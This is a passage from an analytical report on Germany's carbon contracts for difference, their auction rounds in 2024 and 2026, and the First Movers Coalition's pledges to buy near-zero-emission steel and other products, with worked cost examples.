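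Free allowances can reduce the clean plant's advantage and so increase what the state must pay. Suppose the conventional competitor receives 80,000 free allowances and the clean plant none. The competitor then pays for only 30,000 of its 110,000 tonnes, while the clean plant pays for all 10,000 of its own. The clean plant buys 20,000 fewer allowances, which saves it €1.4 million at €70 each, or €14 for each tonne it avoids. Lösch and colleagues call this €14 the effective CO2 price and would subtract it, instead of the market price, from the strike price. The state would then pay €13.6 million instead of €8 million. Hoogsteyn and colleagues note that the EU now gives the same free allocation regardless of how a company makes the product, which should solve the problem in principle. Free allowances for energy-intensive industry are due to end by 2034 in any case.

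According to CMS's *After EU Commission's first decision on Carbon Contracts for Difference*, yearly payments under the first German contracts start only when the plant begins operating, but the company can show the contract to its lenders during construction.

### Why the strike price follows energy costs

In the example, cheaper hydrogen cuts the plant's extra running costs from €10 million to €8 million, so the strike price falls to €130 and the payment to €6 million. Cheaper natural gas has the opposite effect. For instance, it reduces the cost of conventional ammonia, so a clean ammonia plant needs more support to compete.

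Blömer's reason for this indexation is that energy prices can be as big a risk to a clean plant as the carbon price. Lösch and colleagues report that Germany's price index for imported coal fell from 125 in 2019 to 96 in 2020, then rose to 169 in 2021. With a fixed strike price, a company would have to bid high enough to survive the bad years, and taxpayers would pay for that safety margin in the good years too.

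Germany adjusts the strike price using market price indices rather than the company's own bills. If the indices imply a saving of €2 million and the company saves €2.5 million, it keeps the extra €0.5 million. A company that could pass every bill to the state would have no reason to bargain with suppliers or save energy. The indices exclude taxes, levies and grid fees. The company has to state its planned energy use and output for all 15 years upfront, which is difficult with a new technology.

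Hydrogen has no established market price, so Germany uses an index based on the cost of producing it. Lösch and colleagues had suggested using the electricity price, since electricity is the main cost of making green hydrogen. Either index may differ from what the plant pays for hydrogen. If the strike price falls to €130 while the plant's supplier still charges the old price, the plant loses €2 million a year. The German rules therefore allow a change of index during the contract.

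Lösch and colleagues also suggest letting a company with a long-term hydrogen contract opt out of indexation for its hydrogen costs. This would encourage the firm orders that hydrogen producers lack. The company would have to choose at the start, though, because if it could opt out later, it would do so only when it stood to gain.

### Why only direct emissions count

California's carbon limits include emissions from raw materials and transport. The German formula counts only emissions from the plant itself, because the EU ETS does the same. Companies already report these figures, independent verifiers check them, and the benchmarks use the same boundaries. Lösch and colleagues warn that a wider count would need more monitoring and make it less clear which company can claim a reduction. Power stations also need allowances, so the carbon price already covers emissions from generating the electricity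 that a clean plant buys.

The weakness is that a plant gets full credit for using hydrogen even if making the hydrogen caused emissions elsewhere. If those came to 40,000 tonnes in the example, the true saving would be 60,000 tonnes, and the state's €8 million would work out at €133 per tonne saved instead of €80. Germany limits the problem by accepting only hydrogen that meets the EU's definition of green or low-carbon, but "low-carbon" can include hydrogen made from natural gas if the producer captures enough of the CO2. NewClimate Institute's *Assessing safeguards for hydrogen sustainability in Germany’s carbon contracts for difference* (2025) recommends stricter accounting of emissions along the supply chain and limiting the state's cover for price risk to green hydrogen.

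### Why the state reserves more than it expects to pay

If the carbon price stayed at €70 for 15 years, the example contract would cost the government €120 million. If the price fell to €20, the government would owe €13 million a year, or €195 million in total. If more expensive hydrogen also raised the strike price to €200, the total would be €270 million. The government doesn't expect that outcome, but it must be able to pay that amount because it has signed the contract.

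Germany limits the risk by capping the grant for each year. Blömer describes the cap as high enough to cover most scenarios, and the company bears any loss beyond it. The government's published budgets for its contracts are these caps, so they overstate the likely cost.

EEX points out that the EU's Innovation Fund would be a poor source of money for these contracts. The fund depends on revenue from selling allowances, so it has the least money when carbon is cheap, which is when the contracts cost most.

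### Where the protection runs out

The contract fully stabilises a plant's income only if the benchmark matches the emissions of the producers who set the market price. Hoogsteyn and colleagues doubt that any benchmark chosen in advance can do this. Suppose the benchmark assumes that these producers emit 110,000 tonnes, but they emit 130,000 and nobody receives free allowances. The product's price then includes higher carbon costs than the formula assumes, and the clean plant gains €1.4 million a year at a carbon price of €70, or €3.4 million at €170. If those producers later cut their emissions to 90,000 tonnes, the plant loses the same amounts instead.

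Repayments could become a serious problem late in the contract. At a carbon price of €170, the plant owes €2 million because the formula is based on the assumption that customers pay for carbon in the product's price. If other clean plants set the product's price by then, a high carbon price may not raise the plant's income, but it would still owe the money. Signing early could then leave the plant worse off than a rival that waited.

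Hoogsteyn and colleagues suggest shorter contracts, a limit on repayments or a benchmark that falls over time, though they regard each as a partial solution. The German contract lets the company leave permanently with two to three years' notice. Table.Media's *Carbon dioxide (CO₂) difference contracts* (2026) reports that new funding guidelines also cap repayments. The cap makes the contract safer for companies, but taxpayers give up part of the repayments they would have received at high carbon prices.

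A company might also earn extra by selling its output as green. The state could ignore this income and hope that competition leads companies to bid lower, or subtract it from the payment, which requires someone to work out the premium on each product. Lösch and colleagues also consider leaving green sales out of the contract. If the company could decide this each year, it would sell everything outside the contract whenever it owed a repayment. In the example, it would avoid the €2 million bill, and the state would still have to pay when carbon prices were low but would have no right to be repaid when they were high.

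### When theory favours the contract

Jeddi, Lencz and Wildgrube (2021), in *Complementing carbon prices with Carbon Contracts for Difference*, modelled when a CCfD benefits society as a whole. In their model, many small companies make an irreversible decision about whether to invest in emission-free production. The government can set the carbon price after they invest, commit to a price beforehand, or offer CCfDs and set the price later. The ideal carbon price equals the damage that a tonne of CO2 does.

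Without uncertainty, all three policies work equally well and the contract adds nothing. The results change if nobody yet knows how high the damage will be and companies dislike risk. When the government sets the price later, the number of companies that invest is proportional to

expected carbon price − running cost − λσ.

Here the running cost is the extra cost of operating cleanly per tonne of CO2 avoided, σ (the standard deviation) measures how widely the carbon price might vary, and λ measures how much companies dislike risk. With invented values of €150, €90, €20 and 0.75, the result is 150 − 90 − 15 = 45. Without the risk term it would be 60, so a quarter of the worthwhile investment does not happen.

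A CCfD with a strike price of €150 removes the risk term. Committing to a carbon price of €150 would also remove it, but everyone else would then face that price even if the damage turned out to be €100 or €200. The CCfD gives the investors certainty and still lets the government correct the carbon price for everyone else. In the model, a CCfD is never worse than committing early to a carbon price.

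A carbon contract for difference (CCfD) can be worse than a flexible carbon price alone. Suppose the plant's running cost is €110 a tonne and the damage turns out to be €60. With a guaranteed €150, the plant keeps running, and society spends €110 to avoid €60 of damage. At 100,000 tonnes a year, that wastes €5 million annually. Without the contract, the owner would have shut the plant. EWI, the Cologne energy institute that published the model, concludes that the state should not offer a CCfD if this outcome is likely enough. Jeddi and colleagues add that a longer contract may make it more likely.

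Indexation increases this danger. A plant with a fixed strike price of €150 will stop if its running cost rises to €170, but if the strike price rises with energy costs, the plant will keep running at public expense. Hoogsteyn and colleagues would prefer companies to allow for energy risk in their bids or buy electricity under long-term contracts, but they accept that fewer companies might then take part. Germany's choice of indexation is reasonable for the first plants of a kind, because the aim is to learn whether they work, but it would be harder to justify for later ones.

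The model probably understates the benefits of CCfDs in the early years of a technology, since it omits what other companies learn from the first plants. It also assumes that a low carbon price means low damage. The EU ETS price can fall because of a recession or a generous cap, and closing a clean plant for that reason could be a mistake. However, the model also leaves out the economic cost of raising taxes to pay for the contracts, which would reduce their net benefit.

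Chiappinelli and Neuhoff (2020) make a different case for the contracts in *Time-Consistent Carbon Pricing*. In their model, companies are large enough to influence policy, and they hold back investment in the hope that the government will respond with a higher carbon price. A guaranteed price removes this reason to wait. The problem is similar to the problem of trust that Helm and Hepburn started from, except that companies act strategically as well as the government.

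### Do the contracts undermine the carbon market?

EEX objects that companies with CCfDs would trade fewer allowances because they would no longer need to protect themselves against changes in the carbon price, and that the market price would then become a less reliable guide for everyone else. EEX runs allowance auctions and a trading platform, so it would lose business if trading fell. It also argues that companies can already manage the risk by trading carbon futures. But Jeddi and colleagues point out that few EU ETS futures run for more than three years, while a plant needs protection for 15. There is therefore little long-term trading for the contracts to reduce. They could reduce short-term trading if they covered much of industry, but Blömer advises against such broad coverage.

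EEX is also concerned that companies with contracts would benefit from a low carbon price, because the state would then pay them more. The worked example shows why this is mostly wrong. The plant loses in the market exactly what it gains from the state, so changes in the carbon price leave it better or worse off only when the benchmark is inaccurate.

The state gains from a high carbon price, which supporters see as an advantage because it discourages the government from weakening its climate policy. The Canadian Climate Institute's *Why uncertainty regarding the value of future carbon credits* argues that guaranteeing a minimum price for credits costs a government nothing as long as the government prevents an oversupply. That holds when the guaranteed price is near the expected market price and the government controls the supply of credits. It applies less well to Germany, which can pay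 far more than the market price and has to agree the EU's cap with the other member states.

By 2025 the carbon price had passed €60, but it was still far too low to make hydrogen steel competitive. In 2021 EEX had cited studies in which a price of about €60 made several clean technologies competitive, and had asked whether low carbon prices had become "a debate of the past".

The hardest objection to answer is that CCfDs may not reduce total emissions. The EU ETS fixes the number of allowances, so when the example plant avoids 100,000 tonnes, a power station or refinery can buy the 100,000 allowances it no longer needs and emit the same amount. Economists call this the waterbed effect. The state would have spent €8 million in a year to move emissions from one company to another. The EU's market stability reserve may withdraw some of these allowances when there is a large surplus, but nobody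 can count on it to withdraw all 100,000.

Defenders can reply that CCfDs are meant to develop technology. Blömer names innovation as the German scheme's main goal, ahead of emission cuts. As the cap falls towards zero, steel and chemical companies will need processes that work at full scale, and governments will agree to a lower cap more easily if those processes exist. This is a good reason to pay for early plants, but it means the tonnes avoided under a CCfD are a poor measure of its effect on the climate. The plant's 100,000 tonnes would be certain to reduce the EU's total only if the EU lowered the cap by the same amount.

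## Auctioning the contracts in Germany, 2024 to 2026

A carbon contract for difference (CCfD) commits the state to a strike price for 15 years, but the company knows far better than the government what its new process will cost. Germany therefore sets the price by auction. Companies bid the strike price they would accept, and the bids that need the least public money per tonne of CO2 avoided should win. The government then does not need to negotiate with each company or go through its accounts. When the economy ministry, BMWK, announced the first contracts, it said it had dropped the usual review of individual projects because it expected companies to bid competitively. A good result therefore depends on enough companies taking part.

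### From a project outline to a yearly payment

A company can bid only if it has taken part in a preliminary phase. The first preliminary phase began in June 2023 and gave companies three months to submit a project outline. According to Blömer, the body running the scheme then told each applicant whether its project was eligible and which sector and emissions benchmark applied. The ministry also used the outlines to design the call for bids and to prepare its application to the European Commission. *Germany*, a review of the scheme by the law firm Baker McKenzie, explains that the Commission has to approve each round because the contracts count as state aid.

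To be eligible in 2024, a plant had to fall under the EU ETS, make an industrial product mainly in Germany and use a process that was not yet widespread. An equivalent conventional plant had to emit at least 10,000 tonnes of CO2 a year. The new plant's emissions had to be at least 60% below the benchmark within three years of starting up and at least 90% below it by the end of the contract. The hypothetical hydrogen plant in the previous section would just qualify, because its emissions of 10,000 tonnes are 91% below the benchmark of 110,000, but it would not qualify if it emitted 12,000 tonnes.

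Each company then submits one sealed bid in euros per tonne avoided. The bid can cover the extra cost of equipment, energy and infrastructure. In 2024 the ministry accepted no bid above €600 a tonne. It based 80% of a bid's score on cost and 20% on how far the plant would cut emissions in its first five years. It then planned to fund bids in order of score until the money ran out, without giving any group of sectors more than a third of the budget.

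Since a winner's own bid becomes its strike price, a company that could manage on €150 a tonne has a reason to bid higher, and only the risk of losing to a cheaper bidder restrains it. On 100,000 tonnes a year, winning with a bid of €200 would bring in an extra €5 million annually, or €75 million over the contract.

After signing, the company generally has 36 months to start the plant, as CMS notes. The ministry pays once a year, after the company has met that year's target. A company that falls short receives less or pays a penalty. If the example plant, paid €80 a tonne, avoided 80,000 tonnes instead of 100,000, it would receive €6.4 million instead of €8 million, before any penalty.

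The ministry relaxed these conditions for the second round. Baker McKenzie reports that a company needs advance approval only if it will deviate by 5% or more from the agreed emission cut or energy source. Blömer adds that a company can start late without penalty if it is waiting for others to build infrastructure, such as a hydrogen pipeline.

### What the first round bought

Bidding ran from 12 March to 11 July 2024, with a budget of €4 billion. The ministry received 17 bids for a total of up to €5.3 billion, and in October it signed 15 contracts worth at most €2.8 billion. Clean Energy Wire's *Germany awards first companies with pioneering ‘climate contract’ scheme* reports that the ministry expected them to save about 17 million tonnes of CO2 over 15 years. The ministry's English press release gives the figure as 17 billion tonnes, which is clearly a mistake, as it equals about 25 years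 of Germany's total emissions at their 2023 level. With the correct figure, the most the state could pay is

€2.8 billion ÷ 17 million tonnes ≈ €165 per tonne.

This figure is a cap, and the ministry expects to pay substantially less. It also leaves out the part that the carbon price covers, so it is not an average strike price. Blömer says nobody can work out the winning bids from the published results. MNI's *EMISSIONS* (2024) quotes €27–55 a tonne from the research firm BNEF, but its wording makes it unclear whether this is the price or how far the price fell below BNEF's forecasts.

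Keeping the bids secret makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether the state got a good deal. Secrecy may still be sensible when few companies compete, because bidders who knew the highest winning price could bid just below it in the next auction.

Judging by their main business, four of the winners make paper or packaging, three make glass or insulation, two make bricks, two make chemicals and two work with metals. The sugar company Südzucker and the adhesive tape maker tesa won the other two contracts. Blömer found that the money went to five of the seven sectors the ministry had defined. Four of those five sectors received between €500 million and €820 million each, and in every funded sector one project received more than half of the sector's money.

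Electrification accounts for about half of the projects and half of the money. BASF, for example, plans a large heat pump to make steam from waste heat. The law firm Osborne Clarke counts five winners that intend to use hydrogen, and Blömer notes that such projects often combine hydrogen with electricity or biomass.

The round was small compared with what the government had promised. If all 15 plants perform as planned, they will avoid about 1.1 million tonnes a year, less than 0.2% of Germany's emissions in 2023. Economy minister Robert Habeck said when the programme started that it could save 350 million tonnes by 2045. The first round would deliver about 5% of that. The maximum grants average €187 million a year, while Bellona cites an estimate by the Agora think tanks that the contracts need €2.4 billion a year until 2030. The chemical industry association VCI welcomed the contracts but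 argued they suit only selected plants and most of industry needs cheaper energy, lower taxes and less bureaucracy.

There is little public information on whether the winners are building. Under the 36-month rule, most of the plants don't have to be running until October 2027, so a lack of delivered tonnes would not yet count as failure. Blömer thinks the round can't be judged for a few years, until the plants are producing. If a winner gives up, the government pays it nothing but will have set aside money for years that another project could have used.

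### More money requested than available, but too few bidders

Blömer calls the 2024 round undersubscribed. The ministry awarded only €2.8 billion of the €4 billion budget, so there can't have been enough eligible bids to use up the money, even though companies asked for €5.3 billion.

The ministry had limited each project to €1 billion. If the winners received the amounts they had applied for, the two losing bids totalled €2.5 billion, so at least one was over the limit. Blömer similarly concludes that the losing bids were too large or failed the final eligibility check. It therefore seems that every eligible bid won and that the 80/20 scoring did not affect who got a contract.

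Even so, the winners risked losing if they bid too high. They did not know how many others would bid, and about 100 projects had gone through the preliminary phase, so a careful company would have expected strong competition. That uncertainty may have kept bids down in 2024, but it is less likely to do so again. Companies that expect few rivals and money left over can ask for more, and then only the price ceiling firmly protects taxpayers. The ceiling of €600 a tonne was more than three times the average maximum grant, so it offered little protection.

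The drop from 100 projects to 17 bids also shows that the preliminary phase is a poor measure of demand. An outline costs much less to prepare than a binding bid, and submitting one lets a company decide later whether to bid. Some of the companies that dropped out may never have been close to an investment decision.

### Why steel and cement stayed away

Primary steel, cement and lime received nothing. Cement and lime missed out because the ministry excluded carbon capture, which most near-zero cement projects rely on, from the final call. Germany did not yet have the legal framework for it.

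Blömer thinks the limit of €1 billion per project probably kept out large direct-reduction steel plants, along with some of the bigger chemical projects. A rough calculation with the Argus prices from the first section supports this for steel made with clean hydrogen. The cost gap was €544 per tonne of steel. At a carbon price of €70, avoiding about 1.8 tonnes of CO2 is worth roughly €125, which leaves about €420 for the state to pay. For a plant making a million tonnes of steel a year, that comes to

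€420 × 1 million tonnes × 15 years = €6.3 billion.

This is more than six times the limit and more than the budget for the entire round. The real figure could be much lower if hydrogen becomes cheaper, and the calculation excludes any carbon cost already included in the price of conventional steel. But at those prices, the government would need to both remove the limit and provide a much larger budget to bring in a full-size hydrogen steel plant.

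The ministry had planned a second auction focused on larger projects. Eurometal's *Germany launches first climate CFD tender with Eur4 billion on offer* reported in 2024 that this auction would open that summer and that two more would follow in 2025.

### A second round almost two years late

None of those auctions took place on time. The ministry opened a new preliminary phase in July 2024, and companies submitted outlines for 130 projects. In November the governing coalition collapsed before passing a budget for 2025. The European Commission approved a second round in March 2025, but the new government first had to decide whether to keep the programme.

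It kept the programme, changed the rules and restarted the preliminary phase. CMS's *The funding programme for the decarbonisation of industry will be continued* (2025) dates the restart to 6 October 2025. The planned budget was then €6 billion, according to Enerdata's *Germany launches €6bn decarbonisation program for heavy industries*, but it was €5 billion when the auction opened on 5 May 2026. Bids were due by 7 September 2026, according to CMS (2026), almost 26 months after the first round had closed.

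Clean Energy Wire's *Germany launches 5-billion-euro second round of industry transition support scheme* (2026) reports that opposition politicians and economists complained that the delay hurt companies that needed certainty to plan. The complaint is serious because a CCfD protects a company from changes in climate policy only once the company has signed. Until then, the company depends on the government to hold the auction. A factory owner who had to replace a furnace in 2025 could not wait for the new rules and may have bought another gas furnace that will run for decades.

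The main changes between the two rounds were as follows.

| Rule | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | €4 billion | €5 billion |
| Smallest project, by conventional emissions | 10,000 tonnes of CO2 a year | 5,000 tonnes |
| First reduction target | 60% within three years | 50% after four years |
| Final reduction target | 90% | 85% |
| Carbon capture | Excluded | Allowed, mainly for emissions that are hard to avoid |
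| Ranking | 80% cost, 20% early reductions | Cost only |

For a plant with a benchmark of 110,000 tonnes, the new final target allows 16,500 tonnes of emissions a year instead of 11,000. The state does not pay for the extra 5,500 tonnes. However, a plant that starts in 2030 will finish its contract around the end of 2044, just before Germany is supposed to be climate neutral, and could still be emitting 15% of its benchmark. Its owner might then have to invest again to eliminate the rest.

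The looser targets should still ease the first round's biggest problem, a shortage of bidders. A company that can electrify most of its heat but needs gas for one last step may now qualify. The ministry also introduced a reference for industrial steam so that chemical parks, where many companies share a steam supply, could take part. Blömer thinks changes to the scheme should aim above all for more competition and less complexity.

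BMWE's *CO2-Differenzverträge treffen auf breites Interesse in der Industrie* (2026), a press release of 18 September, reports broad interest from industry in its title. That is weak evidence of a competitive auction, since the first round also attracted broad interest before most of the companies dropped out. The number and value of eligible bids would be much better evidence. The round was still running on 20 October, according to Jendrischik's *Reiche gibt Wasserstoff in der Industrie eigenes Budget* (2026).

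### One auction for unlike technologies

The 2026 round ranks paper mills, cement kilns, chemical plants and all other projects together by how much public money they need per tonne of CO2 avoided. This avoids the most emissions for the money. Suppose a paper mill bids €130 a tonne for electric heat and a cement plant bids €210 for carbon capture. At a carbon price of €70, the state would pay the mill €60 a tonne and the cement plant €140. With €100 million a year, it could avoid about 1.7 million tonnes at such paper mills or 0.7 million at such cement plants.

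But cement makers would learn nothing about carbon capture from the paper mill's success. Bellona argues that low-cost projects do not necessarily contribute much to transforming industry. Cement plants are scattered around the country, so moving their CO2 to storage costs more than it does for other capture projects. A cement plant could therefore lose the auction because of its location, even if Germany will need its technology.

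The scheme's main goal is innovation, and the waterbed effect may cancel out the emissions it avoids. Ranking bids only by cost per tonne therefore puts the most weight on the least certain benefit. A single ranking by cost per tonne would make sense if the goal were to cut emissions cheaply.

The scheme's rules offer several ways to give expensive sectors a chance. The ministry can create separate budgets, limit how much one sector may win or set a different price ceiling for each sector. It can also adjust bids using those ceilings. One way of doing this would be to divide each bid by the ceiling for its sector. With a ceiling of €160 for paper and €300 for cement, the two bids would become

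€130 ÷ €160 = 81% for the paper mill and €210 ÷ €300 = 70% for the cement plant.

The cement plant would now rank first. But the ministry has to know roughly what each technology should cost to set the ceilings, and the auction was supposed to make that unnecessary. If the ceiling for cement is too high, an overpriced cement project can beat a good paper project. Companies also have a reason to exaggerate their costs when the ministry consults them.

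Bellona prefers separate sector budgets and wants the government to publish the method for setting them. It suggests multiplying each sector's emissions by its estimated cost per tonne avoided, so that a sector with the same emissions as another but twice the cost would get twice the money. The calculation could also favour early-stage technologies. This method would be more transparent than deciding the shares case by case, but it would still rely on cost estimates. Separate budgets would also divide an already small group of bidders. The 15 winners of 2024 came from five sectors, an average of three per sector. Three bidders have little reason to bid low if their sector's budget can pay for all of them.

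The Netherlands has the same problem on a larger scale, because its SDE++ scheme, the model for Germany's, ranks renewable energy, heat production and carbon capture projects in one auction by the support each needs per tonne of emissions avoided. Blömer explains that SDE++ pays capture projects through a CCfD and energy producers through a similar contract based on energy prices. Germany compares a narrower range of projects because it admits only industrial plants with processes that are not yet widespread and requires deep emission cuts from all of them. SDE++ is therefore better suited to finding low-cost reductions across the economy, while the German rules give more protection to new industrial processes. Blömer sees the newer Austrian and French schemes as also favouring emission cuts, since their reduction targets are less demanding than Germany's. The French scheme sets the contract's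 carbon price in advance, so companies still bear the risk that the real price differs.

Jendrischik reports that Germany plans to reserve at least €1.5 billion in the 2027 round for hydrogen projects, which will then compete only with one another. Bellona had criticised the 2026 conditions as worse for hydrogen than for other ways of cutting emissions. The change gives hydrogen producers a better chance of finding the customers they lack, but €1.5 billion over 15 years is €100 million a year. At €420 per tonne of steel, that would support about 240,000 tonnes of hydrogen steel a year, well below the output of a typical new plant.

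A separate budget could also lead the state to pay for hydrogen where electricity would do the same job for less. In the 2026 round, a company that wants to keep burning natural gas or biomass must prove that direct electrification is technically impossible, but a company that wants to use hydrogen need not. As long as all projects compete for the same money, a hydrogen furnace is likely to lose to a cheaper electric one. With a reserved budget, it could win. Jendrischik notes that the ministry has not said whether it will give electrification priority within that budget. The spending would be easier to justify for uses such as ammonia and ore-based steel, where hydrogen does more than supply heat.

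## Pooling company pledges in the First Movers Coalition

A hydrogen plant that wins a German contract still has to find customers. The First Movers Coalition tries to provide them by getting companies to promise, years ahead, to buy clean products. President Biden announced it in November 2021 at COP26, the UN climate conference in Glasgow. The office of John Kerry, then the US climate envoy, founded it with the World Economic Forum. A US fact sheet reprinted in India Education Diary's *Launching the First Movers Coalition at the 2021 UN Climate Change Conference* also lists the Commerce and Energy departments as collaborators.

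The US government's role has since become less visible. A State Department adviser co-signed the foreword to a July 2024 status report, the World Economic Forum's *First Movers Coalition* (2024). Two years later, only the Forum's head of programme signed the foreword to *Beyond the Premium*, the coalition's report on metals. The coalition's current web page, the World Economic Forum's *First Movers Coalition*, lists 15 government partners and mentions no US role. It is unclear whether the US has formally left. Most of the companies have stayed, and membership grew from 35 at the launch to 102 in July 2026.

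### What a steel buyer signs

A company joins by making a pledge in at least one of seven sectors. The steel pledge requires at least 10% of the steel a company buys to be near-zero-emission by 2030, so a carmaker that buys 100,000 tonnes a year would need at least 10,000 tonnes of clean steel. In the Argus figures from the first section, clean steel costs €1,074 a tonne to make, €516 more than the selling price of ordinary steel. At that price, the pledge would cost the carmaker about €5.2 million a year, adding about 9% to its €56 million steel bill.

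The emissions limit depends on how much scrap the steel contains. In the original pledge, the First Movers Coalition's *Steel commitment*, the limit slides from 0.4 tonnes of CO2 per tonne of crude steel with no scrap to 0.1 tonnes with all scrap. For steel with 30% scrap it is

0.4 − (0.3 × 0.30) = 0.31 tonnes.

By July 2024 the coalition had lowered the limit for steel made entirely from scrap to 0.05 tonnes, following guidance from the IEA. The limit at 30% scrap is now 0.4 − (0.35 × 0.30) = 0.295 tonnes, so a mill emitting 0.30 tonnes would have met the old limit but exceeds the new one. The limit covers emissions from preparing the raw materials through casting the steel, and carbon offsets do not count toward meeting it.

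The scale slides because melting scrap avoids ironmaking, the step that emits the most. With a flat limit of 0.4, buyers could meet the pledge with scrap steel made using clean power, without anyone building a new kind of ironworks. The pledge also requires the steel to come from a plant using breakthrough technology.

These limits are far stricter than California's. The Gerdau mill, at 466 kg per tonne, easily passes the state's limit for beams but would fail the coalition's even if it used no scrap, though its figure also includes rolling the steel. The stricter limits prevent the reshuffling that weakens California's rule, because so little steel meets them. Steel Times International reports that operating plants can make only about 60,000 tonnes of green steel a year, or about 0.003% of the 1.8 billion tonnes the world produces. Coalition members therefore cannot keep their promises by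 redirecting steel that already exists. They need new plants, and many of the planned ones are late.

### The other six pledges

The 2024 status report gives the terms of the pledges for the remaining sectors and the number of companies that had signed each one, including 27 for steel.

| Sector | What members promise by 2030 | Threshold | Companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | To replace at least 5% of conventional jet fuel | Life-cycle emissions at least 85% lower | 28 |
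| Shipping | Carriers: at least 5% clean fuel. Cargo owners: 10% of goods on ships using it, and 100% by 2040 | Zero-emission fuel | 17 |
| Trucking | At least 30% of heavy trucks and 100% of medium trucks bought or used | Zero-emission, such as battery or hydrogen | 16 |
| Aluminium | At least 10% of the aluminium bought that is made from ore | Below 3 tonnes of CO2 equivalent per tonne | 19 |
| Cement and concrete | At least 10% of purchases | Below 184 kg per tonne of cement, or 70–144 kg per m³ of concrete, depending on strength | 7 |
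| Carbon removal | Contracts for at least 50,000 tonnes or $25 million | Storage for more than 1,000 years | 11 |

A company can meet the carbon removal pledge by signing contracts before anyone has taken the CO2 out of the air. Most of the other pledges require companies to receive the product by 2030.

Some buyers think the thresholds are too strict to do much good. At a coalition meeting in Geneva in March 2026, one of them argued that a large trade in aluminium below 8 tonnes of CO2 equivalent per tonne could cut emissions more than a tiny trade below 3 tonnes. Aluminium from China's coal-powered smelters averages 17–18 tonnes, and aluminium made with hydropower 4–5 tonnes. Cutting a coal-powered smelter's emissions to 8 tonnes would save over 9 tonnes per tonne of metal, while cutting a hydropowered smelter's to 3 would save less than 2. The argument holds if smelters change their power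 supply. If buyers switch to existing hydropowered smelters instead, the coal-powered metal goes to someone else and the looser limit achieves little.

In 2024 the World Economic Forum estimated that the pledges would create $16 billion of yearly demand by 2030 and cut emissions by 31 million tonnes a year. Aviation accounted for 9.6 million of those tonnes, according to the Forum's *COP28* (2023). In January 2026, the Forum's *First Movers Coalition Impact Brief* (2026) raised the demand estimate to more than $19 billion but lowered the emission cuts to 26 million tonnes. Higher prices or a change in the calculation could explain why demand rose while the cuts fell. The $19 billion covers the whole price of the products, not only the premium, so dividing it by the 26 million tonnes (about $730 a tonne) does not give the cost of avoiding a tonne of CO2.

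Both figures assume that every member keeps its promise. They are also small compared with what a single large producer can do. An adviser to a Chinese aluminium company told the Geneva meeting that the company expected to cut 30–40 million tonnes by 2030, mostly by moving smelters from coal to hydropower and installing solar.

### What members have actually bought

The coalition reports its progress mainly as a number of deals, and the definition of a deal has widened. When the coalition had 96 members, the World Economic Forum's *First Movers Coalition is tackling the climate crisis* counted 94 "offtake agreements". The Forum's later article *Over $16bn* counted around 100 offtake agreements and investments. The Impact Brief counts more than 130 in that wider category, and *Beyond the Premium* counts more than 160 "offtakes, investments and partnerships". These totals don't show how much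 of the growth came from purchases. They also give a letter of intent for some cement the same weight as a contract for millions of tonnes of carbon removal.

Individual deals are more informative. The examples below come from the 2024 status report, *Over $16bn*, and the Accelerating to Zero Coalition's *COP Progress Update*, which covers electric vehicles.

| Buyer and seller | What they signed | What the buyer should get |
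|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Ørsted | Purchase contracts | 3.67 million tonnes of carbon removal over 10–11 years |
| Holcim and Volvo | Order | 1,000 electric trucks by 2030 |
| Fortescue and Liebherr | Order | 360 battery-electric trucks |
| ZF and Stegra | Offtake agreement | €1.5 billion of near-zero steel |
| Marcegaglia and Stegra | Offtake agreement | €1.79 billion of near-zero steel |
| Vattenfall and Cemvision | Letter of intent | Low-emission cement, if the two sides later agree a supply contract |
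| Ørsted and Dillinger | Memorandum of understanding | First access to lower-emission steel plate |

Microsoft's two contracts with Ørsted cover 73 times the minimum carbon removal pledge. They are weak evidence of the coalition's influence, though, because Microsoft has its own carbon removal target and had made about 64% of all engineered carbon removal purchases by mid-2024. Trucks are the easiest product for members to buy now, but even some of those purchases are small. Cemex is adding seven electric concrete mixers, and Toll Group plans to have 28 electric trucks in Australia by 2027.

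Ørsted's deal with Dillinger shows how easily an expected purchase of lower-emission steel can be mistaken for an actual one. Ørsted, which builds offshore wind farms, signed a large supply agreement with the German steelmaker in 2022 and is buying regular steel plate under it. By mid-2025, according to an updated version of the World Economic Forum's *Over $16bn*, Ørsted expected lower-emission plate in 2027 or 2028. The Climate Group, which organises a similar pledge, nevertheless counts an "Ørsted-Dillinger offtake agreement" among the critical breakthroughs that buyers' commitments are supporting in its *2026 SteelZero Impact Report*. *Beyond the Premium* lists the parent company's project at Dillingen as two years late. If that delay is added to the dates Ørsted was given, the lower-emission plate will arrive around the 2030 deadline.

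For steel as a whole, the pledge has so far led to contracts but almost no near-zero steel. Fastmarkets, a price-reporting company, put world output in 2025 at 0 million tonnes in figures it gave the coalition. In a poll after the Geneva meeting, 74% of the attendees who answered were still cautiously optimistic that they could meet their commitments. That is weak evidence, since companies that had given up on their pledges were less likely to attend.

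### The premium nobody can look up

No public market price exists for steel that meets the pledge. The World Economic Forum reports that Fastmarkets' European premium for "green" flat steel fell from €200–300 a tonne in mid-2023 to about €125 in early 2026, but that category includes steel with emissions of up to 0.8 tonnes of CO2 equivalent per tonne, more than the pledge permits. In the US, where most steel already comes from electric furnaces, the premium has been zero since May 2024. Low-carbon aluminium sells for at most $30 a tonne extra in Europe, and it doesn't meet the coalition's threshold either.

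Fastmarkets estimates a premium of €139 for near-zero steel in 2025, falling to €90 by 2035. With next to no output in 2025, the estimate for that year can't reflect much trading. It is also only about a quarter of the €516 that the plant in the carmaker example would need. Sites with cheaper hydrogen would need less, and a higher carbon price would raise the price of ordinary steel, but at a premium of €139 most early plants would still depend on subsidies.

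Stegra, which is building a hydrogen steel plant in northern Sweden, has obtained a premium in its contracts but has not disclosed the amount. In the coalition's poll, 70% of buyers could pass on no more than 30% of the extra cost to their customers. On those terms, the carmaker in the example would recover at most €1.5 million of its €5.2 million, which gives its purchasing department a good reason to wait.

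### Why a bank cannot lend against a pledge

An offtake agreement specifies a seller, a volume, a grade of steel, a delivery date, and either a price or a method for calculating it. A lender can use those terms to estimate the plant's income and compare it with the loan payments. If the buyer backs out, the seller can claim compensation.

A pledge gives the lender none of this. The carmaker has promised to buy 10,000 tonnes from somebody, at a price still to be negotiated, and no supplier can sue if it doesn't. The steel pledge is also "subject to the availability of technology supply". That clause is fair to a company that cannot find near-zero steel, but it makes the promise circular, because the plant needs committed buyers before it can be financed and the buyers are committed only if somebody builds the plant.

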